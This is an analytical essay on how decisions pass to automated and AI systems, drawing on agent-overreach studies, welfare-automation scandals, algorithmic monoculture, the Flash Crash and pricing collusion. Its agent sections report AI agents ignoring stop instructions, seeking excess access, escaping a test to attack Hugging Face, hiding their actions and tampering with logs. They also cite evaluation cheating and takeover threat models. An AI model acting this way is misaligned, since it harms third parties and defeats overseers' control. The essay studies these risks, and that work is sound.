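A mandate is the set of actions somebody has authorized a system to take. A bounded mandate lists those actions or sets limits on them, such as allowing a program to change only pump prices. An open mandate sets a goal and lets the system choose how to reach it. Andon Labs gave Luna an open mandate by giving it a budget and a shop to run.

People who let a narrow program choose how to reach a goal hand over little authority, because the program has so few means to choose from. A broader agent that can write, buy, negotiate and program may reach the goal by a route that its owner never considered, and so never forbade. The owner can still set limits, but she has to think of them herself.

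*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, and marked each rule "allow", "ask" or "never". A third group left the decisions to an automated reviewer.

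The people who wrote rules in advance had the weakest protection. They stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that judged each action as it came. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The groups' tasks differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why the rules failed, but it suggests that people find it hard to commit to a limit before they see a specific case.

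*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has actually asked for. For example, an assistant with access to a user's calendar may be able to cancel a meeting that the user never asked it to cancel.

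It is impractical for people to approve every step of a long job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make decisions at set points, which operators choose based on the risk and whether the action can be undone. It also recommends that agents earn more freedom by proving reliable. The second approach would work best where an agent's record on one kind of task is a good guide to how it will do on the next, but an agent with an open mandate may next face a kind of task it has never done.

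### Who chooses the questions

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss and the subordinate start with the same list of projects. The subordinate can influence the boss by choosing which results to report, but he can't change the list. A fuel-pricing program is even more limited because it answers only one question. A general agent can also propose what to decide next. A manager who picks well among three suppliers may still have lost some control if the agent left the best one off the list.

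So far, people mostly keep the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimates that people made about 70% of these decisions, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Anthropic used an AI model to sort the decisions and left out sessions in which no person took part, where people presumably decide less.

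Even the 70% may overstate users' control. In the earlier study of autonomy, Claude Code most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, but only from options the agent wrote. Whether this matters depends on whether the user knows enough to ask for something else.

### Losing the people who could check

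A person can be well informed because she has just investigated, or because she has done the work for years. Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to keep the decisions they know from experience. When a system takes over the work, people no longer gain that experience, and their chance of being well informed may fall in ways that a few hours of effort can't repair.

In the Claude Code data, 15% of sessions ended in success that Anthropic could verify from evidence such as passing tests when users seemed to be novices in the subject, compared with 28% to 33% when users had at least intermediate knowledge. Novices were also far more likely to give up when something went wrong. Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to code, so an accountant who understood the accounts could direct the agent well. But accountants learn much of their trade from routine work, which a firm might give to an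 agent first.

A narrow program usually leaves people in place who can judge its work. If the pricing program goes wrong, a buyer or a bookkeeper may notice that sales don't match deliveries, and the firm can bring in an outside consultant who knows the fuel trade. An AGI could do all three of their jobs as well. If firms everywhere used it that way, there might be nobody left who was both independent of the system and able to judge its work. Enough narrow programs could have the same result, though one general system might produce it at lower cost.

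A system's breadth can also help people keep authority over decisions. A general system can explain a contract to a manager who could never have read it alone, which makes it easier to be informed. A second system can also check the first one's work, and in Anthropic's test it did this far better than people. Someone must still be able to tell whether the checker is reliable and whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks, though this is a smaller task than judging each decision.

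### Agents that go beyond their mandate

In all these cases a person lets the system decide, if only by not paying attention. In 2026, agents also did things that nobody had authorized, and some of these were ordinary office mishaps. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to use a role with full administrative control, but the automated check blocked it.

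A far more serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks went outside the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI later found that its own agents were responsible and let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the attack. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the researchers found that the agents had cooperated on a large scale and tried to disguise their actions. A few agents briefly considered alerting a person, but none did. Most of the participating agents seem to have been seeking information about how the test was scored.

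In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can always overrule her subordinate, but at OpenAI nobody could overrule the agents until someone knew what the agents were doing. Their mandate covered the test but not another company's computers, so this was a breach of formal authority rather than a gradual loss of real authority.

Many researchers see the incident as an alignment failure, in which the agents pursued aims their makers did not want. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in the investigation, thinks it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which she expects would start inside an AI company. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no company has a robust solution. According to Platformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model in a recent study of cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, so the problem isn't confined to one company's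 agents.

Others see the attack as a familiar kind of accident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that complex systems will sometimes fail however well people manage them. The article compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control and disabled about a tenth of the machines on the internet. That failure led to the first computer emergency response team, and the article recommends that governments and companies build similar institutions for AI agents. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* blames more basic lapses: OpenAI didn't monitor the test closely enough, and the agents could tamper with the records of their own actions.

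These two versions of the accident reading are hard to reconcile. If Perrow is right, better management would not have ruled out such an accident, but Haldar thinks standard precautions would probably have caught this one. Haldar's version is more useful in practice, because Haldar names things OpenAI could have done differently.

But better monitoring would only have stopped the agents sooner, and its absence doesn't explain why they tried. The Morris worm spread too fast because of a bug in fixed instructions, while OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves how to reach an aim that nobody had given them. That is hard to describe without something like the alignment reading. However, the test deliberately gave the agents few restrictions and was about breaking into things, so it is weak evidence of what similar agents would do if asked to book flights. Cotra's estimate of how close the incident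 came to a takeover is as much a judgement about future models as a finding about these ones.

The agents' breadth of ability probably played some part. They had formed a mistaken belief about how the test would be scored and treated the scoring as another problem to solve, which a narrow program that scans for security holes can't do. But their skill at intrusion, their freedom to act and their number mattered at least as much, and a purpose-built tool with the same skill and freedom could also do great harm.

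### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose authority over a whole society without any agent breaking a rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures shape everybody's future. At present they give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on course partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it can't ignore all of them for long.
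3. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike, for example, is no threat to an employer who can manage without the strikers.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it.
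6. If people's influence declines everywhere, they may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case unable to meet their basic needs.

In this argument, competition is enough to pass authority to AI systems, even without a sudden leap in capability or an AI that seeks power. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked. A company that insists on careful human oversight may still lose business to one that doesn't, so a manager might want to check more of a system's decisions, and know that she should, but be unable to afford the lost business.

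Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look pleasant. People could grow richer while their influence shrinks. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and oversight boards might need more AI to review the results. Voters and ministers would then have very little real control over the state, even though they would still formally be in charge.

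One objection is that institutions can correct each other. If machines take people's wages, for instance, the state can tax the machines' owners and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison supports the third step but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil was found.

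Breadth matters most at the third step. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. A calculator still needs someone to choose the sum. If a system can choose the sum, do it and act on the answer, people may have no neighbouring job to move to. But the argument depends on how much human work a society can do without, whether one AGI or many narrow systems replace it. Oil revenue, for example, can weaken the tie between a government and its citizens without any AI.

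The outcome also depends on how societies respond. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) includes gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among three example threats, without claiming that it is likely. It suggests that societies can adapt to such threats by making harmful uses of AI harder, limiting the initial damage, or repairing it afterwards. Repair would be difficult after a loss of control, because the people who would have to carry it out would have lost influence.

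An early warning would help, and Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could provide one, such as the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems. The Claude Code figures are a poor substitute because they measure how much freedom programmers give one agent and don't show whether a board of directors would notice if its approvals had become a formality.

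## Decisions already handed to narrow systems

Governments gave important decisions to narrow programs years before anyone could buy a general-purpose agent. Welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used them to look for overpayments or fraud, and wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people. These cases are the best evidence for the claim that narrow systems already change who makes decisions.

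### Robodebt

Many Australian social security payments depend on what a person earned each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, a government scheme popularly known as Robodebt tried to recover overpayments. Its program took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The program divides this evenly over 26 fortnights and records A$500 of income for each, including the 13 when she had no job. It may then count some of her benefit as a debt.

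Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was only a reason to look into a case. Officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking employers for exact figures. Under Robodebt, the government planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little work by officials as possible. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files officials had reviewed in a year. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can demand evidence, later examined the change, and its overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

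The burden of proof moved to the recipient. People had to go online and document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. In early trials only about 40% of people got in touch, so the department could expect most people not to answer. Anyone who didn't answer could end up with a debt and a 10% penalty. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

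Justice Murphy found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission described Robodebt's program as "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The program did not use machine learning, and a spreadsheet could have done its arithmetic. It gained its power over people's lives when the department decided to act on its answers without looking further.

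### Five checks that failed

Lawyers, journalists and tribunal members objected to Robodebt long before it ended, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times.

| When | Who objected or investigated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, who doubted that averaging fitted the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the legal risk |
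| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and welfare groups | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| From 2017 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions | Officials corrected the individual cases and went on averaging |
| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | He reported that the scheme raised accurate debts |
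| August 2018 | An outside law firm, which advised that averaging was not permissible | Officials left the advice in draft and did not act on it |
| 2019 | Two benefit recipients, who went to the Federal Court | The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone |

The tribunal helped some of the people who appealed to it, but nobody else. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, made his first Robodebt ruling in March 2017, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department could have appealed against such rulings to have a higher level of the tribunal settle the principle. Instead it recalculated the debts of the people who had won and ignored the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so others with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear of them.

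The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was legal, but he depended on the departments for the answer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (March 2026) announced that a senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading him. According to the commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), she left the lawyers' 2014 warning out of the first reply. A second reply misleadingly claimed that officials had since adjusted the scheme to deal with the problem. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, which made the scheme harder to stop.

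The Federal Court cases were harder for the government to contain. In the first, officials recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But they also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who told them in September 2019 that averaged income could not prove a debt without other evidence. The government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. In November, more than four years after the scheme began, a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

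### What Australia repaid

The government refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action settlement added about A$112 million, paid in 2022. When Justice Murphy approved that settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and the lawyers went back to court. In June 2026, Justice Beach set aside the original settlement and approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

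Under the new settlement, the government pays another A$475 million in compensation. The terms in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set aside about A$71 million of this for the company that funded the lawsuit. They also suggested a fixed payment of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid wrongful debts, or an individual assessment for those who wanted to claim more. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments after individual assessment to start in mid-2028.

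About 125,000 people registered, and Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Some of the people the government pursued took their own lives.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a program trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, and could stop the allowance and demand documents. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her own small share of the costs might have to repay a whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

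The program replaced officials' judgement about whom to investigate. Unlike Robodebt, it used machine learning, but it had less direct power because a person still decided whether to stop payments. Much of the harm came from a very strict reading of the law and from investigations of whole childcare agencies. Some of those investigations began before the program existed. The affair is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that authority passed to a machine.

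The Dutch tax office wrongly pursued parents for more than a decade. The national ombudsman criticized it in 2017, but the highest court for such cases upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019. A parents' lawyer, two news organizations and a few members of parliament kept pressing the issue. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax office, the government and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. In Australia, the press had exposed the problem early and lawsuits ended it, whereas the Dutch courts were part of the problem for years.

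By the end of 2025, officials had assessed all 69,000-plus applications for redress, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Each parent recognized as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. The total was just over €1.7 billion, according to government answers to the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). At that average, the total implies roughly 42,000 recognized parents.

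The whole recovery operation, which also helps children and former partners, has a budget of €11.3 billion, according to a copy of those answers on berthub.eu. Some parents are still claiming for further losses, and another 286 applied between April and June 2026, according to the official publications site Officiële bekendmakingen. The cabinet had aimed to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, according to an earlier letter on the same site.

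### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The program compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports, sometimes by spreading a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did. If the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who failed to answer in time or ticked the wrong box could receive a finding of fraud that no official had reviewed.

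Fraud requires intent, so MiDAS replaced a judgement about what somebody meant to do. Its evidence was a mismatch between two sets of figures and perhaps an unanswered questionnaire, both of which can have many innocent causes.

Michigan's unemployment agency says that errors in its automated system caused about 40,000 people to be wrongly accused of fraud. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) quotes a court order stating that some had to pay or lost tax refunds "without the opportunity to present exculpatory evidence or otherwise be heard". The automatic findings in the case ran from October 2013 to the end of August 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). They ended a few months after claimants sued in federal court.

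Compensation took much longer. A court gave final approval to a US$20 million settlement in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). About 3,000 people were to get back more than the agency had taken from them. Michigan's Supreme Court had limited eligibility in 2019 to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 claimed. Most of the 40,000 therefore got nothing from the settlement, though some had never paid anything and the agency had refunded others separately.

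### Disputed accounts of target selection in Gaza

In April 2024 the news outlets +972 and Local Call published claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program the military had reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Fortune (2024) summarized the claims but could not verify them. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. They said they spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

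The military had approved the system for wide use after a sample check found it 90% accurate, according to the same sources in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. If both figures are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

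The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. They say they direct strikes only at military targets, and have said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and does not itself determine whom to attack. A spokesman also denied that any Hamas member was "automatically approved for attack" where the military expected 15 to 20 civilian casualties, according to The Washington Times (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets out both accounts.

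The officers and the IDF disagree about how much control people had over the choice of targets. If the officers are right, a person had the formal right to decide, but Lavender largely determined who became a target. If the IDF is right, Lavender organized information and analysts made the decisions. No public records settle the matter. In either case, the people on the list could not contest their scores, and a later correction could not help anyone already killed in a strike.

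### Who gained the authority

In Australia and Michigan, programs took over decisions from officials who used to examine individual cases, and the people who chose the rules gained influence over those cases. When ministers approved Robodebt, they in effect decided hundreds of thousands of cases that officials would no longer examine as they had before. The online system also produced results that nobody had chosen, sometimes deleting income that people had declared or counting the same earnings twice because it had failed to match an employer's name.

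The counterargument is right that narrow systems can shift decision rights. This takes very little intelligence, but it does require an institution that treats their output as final unless somebody proves it wrong. A more capable program might even have done less harm, for example by detecting that a person's pay was irregular.

But ministers and senior officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time. They understood, or could easily have found out, how it worked, and the department could have gone back to checking pay records. None of the three welfare cases shows the people in charge losing effective control in the way the argument about AGI predicts.

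This distinction matters a great deal to a society, which can correct a bad decision only if someone can still change it. A woman billed for a debt she doesn't owe may reasonably feel that the distinction doesn't help her, since she has no say in either case.

### Help from outside

People who think AGI is different can also reply that courts, journalists and staff outside a narrow program's area remain free to correct its mistakes. The welfare cases partly support this reply, because people who did not depend on each program or practice for their own work helped to end it. Robodebt's program could calculate a debt but couldn't write a newspaper article or decide a court case.

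Correction was slow in these same cases, taking nearly two years in Michigan, more than four in Australia and over a decade in the Netherlands. In Australia the Ombudsman lacked reliable information, and the tribunal could not extend its reasoning to people who hadn't appealed. These were failures of people and institutions, and neither body used AI.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, only two of which deal directly with automated decisions. In those two, the commission asked the government to explain in plain language how such systems work, let independent experts examine their rules, and consider creating a body to audit them. Other recommendations would require departments to help the Ombudsman and would make important tribunal rulings public. The commission evidently thought better software alone would not prevent another Robodebt.

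General-purpose systems could weaken outside correction because they can work inside the institutions that provide it. A department might use one to draft its legal advice, the Ombudsman might use another to review that advice, and a newspaper might use a third to decide whether to assign a reporter to the story. If all three made the same mistake about averaging, it could pass every check. Fewer people might also know what had happened. The Royal Commission heard from 115 witnesses, many of whom could explain what they had written or read. If AI had drafted and reviewed most of the documents, fewer people could have done so.

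General systems could also make errors much easier to correct. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the program had calculated the debt, and many recipients lacked the knowledge and confidence to appeal. A general assistant could have compared a notice with old payslips, spotted the income averaging and helped to write the appeal. Officials got away with correcting one case at a time partly because so few people went to the tribunal. This would have been much harder if a hundred thousand people had appealed with the same argument.

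The tribunal would then have needed help with so many appeals, perhaps from an AI system that sorted them. Its members could still have caught the error if they had read enough of the cases themselves to see that they stemmed from the same faulty calculation.

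## One system acting in many places at once

Robodebt's program made the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases because every case went through the same formula. A clerk who misunderstood the rule would have got only her own files wrong, and a colleague might have noticed. Robodebt's program was very narrow, so some effects of scale don't require a general system. The second claim about AGI is that it would let one system do much more than this, so that one flaw could affect more activities.

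### Copying, speed and shared updates

A company that wants a second experienced fuel buyer has to find one or spend months training one, but it can install a second copy of a purchasing program in minutes. The new copy works as well as the first from the start. Copies can run at the same time, and each may work much faster than a person, so the company can get more work done by renting more computers. An update from the maker can improve every copy overnight, while a lesson that one human buyer learns may never reach her colleagues.

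Mistakes spread in the same way. A faulty update can reach every copy, and the copies can work fast enough to do a lot of damage before anyone checks them.

Copying a system also lowers the cost of using it in new places. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Flash Crash* that trading firms can use the same advanced technology in many automated markets with little alteration, which has drastically cut their cost of operating in each one. Such a program still only buys and sells, however many markets it enters. A general agent could do different kinds of work at that scale, such as trading, writing to the regulator about the trades and then rewriting the trading program.

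### When copies fail together

Suppose a company runs n copies of a program, and each copy fails on a given day with probability p. On average np copies fail, whether or not they tend to fail together. Correlation changes how far a particular day may be from the average. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Each copy adds p(1−p) to the variance, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of copies adds ρp(1−p), so

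variance of failures = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the company should expect ten failures a day. If the failures are unrelated, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, which measures the typical distance from the average) is about 3, so most days bring between 7 and 13 failures. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 100. Since the number of failures can't fall below zero, a standard deviation this large means that most days have few or no failures and a small number of days have very many. For example, there might be no failures on 99 days out of 100 and about 1,000 on the remaining day.

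A company with enough staff to repair 20 copies a day could cope with unrelated failures, but a day with 1,000 failures would overwhelm it. A test that measures only how often a single copy fails can't show whether copies fail independently or together. Testing a pair of copies might not help much, because a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the number of failures by only about 5% with two copies. With 10,000 copies, the same correlation makes the standard deviation more than thirty times as large.

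The formula applies equally to spam filters and AGI because it depends on the number of copies and how correlated they are, not on the range of tasks each can do.

### Competitors who follow the same advice

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. Researchers borrow the farming term when they call many organizations' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture." The usual fear is that a sudden change in conditions will make all of them fail at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even if nothing unexpected happens.

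In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy a more accurate one generated by an algorithm, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

For example, suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. If each wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm, the recruiter puts the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's new employee is then:

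| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Both then get 1.236 instead of the 1.241 they would have had with their own recruiters. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which takes the next name on a list that may be wrong instead of getting a fresh opinion of the remaining applicants from its own recruiter.

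The loss in this example is less than half of one percent, and it would disappear if the algorithm were slightly better. If the algorithm put the best applicant first 61% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the possible loss in its own hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves open whether other models of monoculture would show one. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is important mainly because it shows that firms can each choose sensibly and still do worse as a group.

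An average also hides what happens to individuals. If every employer uses the same list, a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates may not get a job anywhere.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Employers might avoid this by buying from different companies, but that helps only if the companies' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Two good models will agree on many right answers, so the researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

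One test had 14,042 questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second test, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Someone who treats disagreement between two models as a warning will therefore often get no warning when both are wrong.

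Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people's wrong answers would probably also match more often than chance. But Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people, on creative tasks, and found the models' responses much more alike than people's. The 60% also can't replace ρ in the formula, because it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question.

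Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. If this pattern continues as models improve, a second model will be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

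Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. Each judge gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The problem was especially noticeable with models from the judge's own company. This is a reason to be cautious about using one AI system to check another, even though Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

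In a simulated job market, 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure injustice. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argue that monoculture, in which firms all use the same algorithm, can help applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those who receive several offers can choose among them. But this doesn't help applicants whom every firm rejects.

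### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko and colleagues quote an account from this report at length.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

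High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade extremely fast, bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell as well. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that their sales increased the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The fast traders also bought and resold contracts among themselves, which added a great deal of volume but few real buyers. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day. Under the fund's rule, all this activity counted as a sign that the market could absorb more.

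The price of the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and outstanding buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Slides from the SEC (2010) list 11,510 trades at prices down 90% or more, and show some securities trading as high as $100,000. The slides also cover "broken trades", which are trades that an exchange later cancels.

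Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. As prices fell, these traders took the last contracts available at each price before slower investors could, which pushed prices down further. The researchers also think such events probably do little harm to how markets distribute money and risk, though they shake some people's confidence.

The programs in the Flash Crash behaved in correlated ways because they reacted to the same prices and volumes, and to each other, not because they were copies with the same flaw. They came from different firms and had different purposes, so buying software from different makers would not have prevented the crash. It depended on speed and on links between programs, each of which performed only one kind of action. A broader system might have helped if it had recognized that the extra volume was mostly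 fast traders trading contracts with each other.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Programs can also affect each other slowly. Two petrol stations across the road from each other would both earn more if neither cut its price, but each has an incentive to undercut the other. Companies that agree to keep prices high usually break the law. Programs might keep prices high without any agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility in simulated markets in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

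Each of their programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. It kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices that both firms had charged in the previous period. With two firms and 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1−α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period).

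Here α controls how quickly the program learns, and δ controls the weight it gives future profits. At first the program chose prices at random. Over time it increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 1, the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. Across the settings they tried, the programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

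To check that this was collusion, the researchers also tested programs that gave less weight to future profits, for which the threat of punishment should matter less. When that weight, δ, fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the score dropped from over 0.8 to 0.16. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish anyone, also priced almost competitively.

In the middle of the tested range, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to finish learning, which would take about 19 months if they changed prices once a minute. They started to raise prices much sooner, but Calvano and colleagues accept that the time needed is an open question. A real market might change before the programs finished learning.

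The German fuel data suggest that something similar can happen outside a simulation. Assad and colleagues estimate that adopting the software raised a station's margin by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rival to match a cut immediately has little reason to make one. In an earlier draft, they reported that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn.

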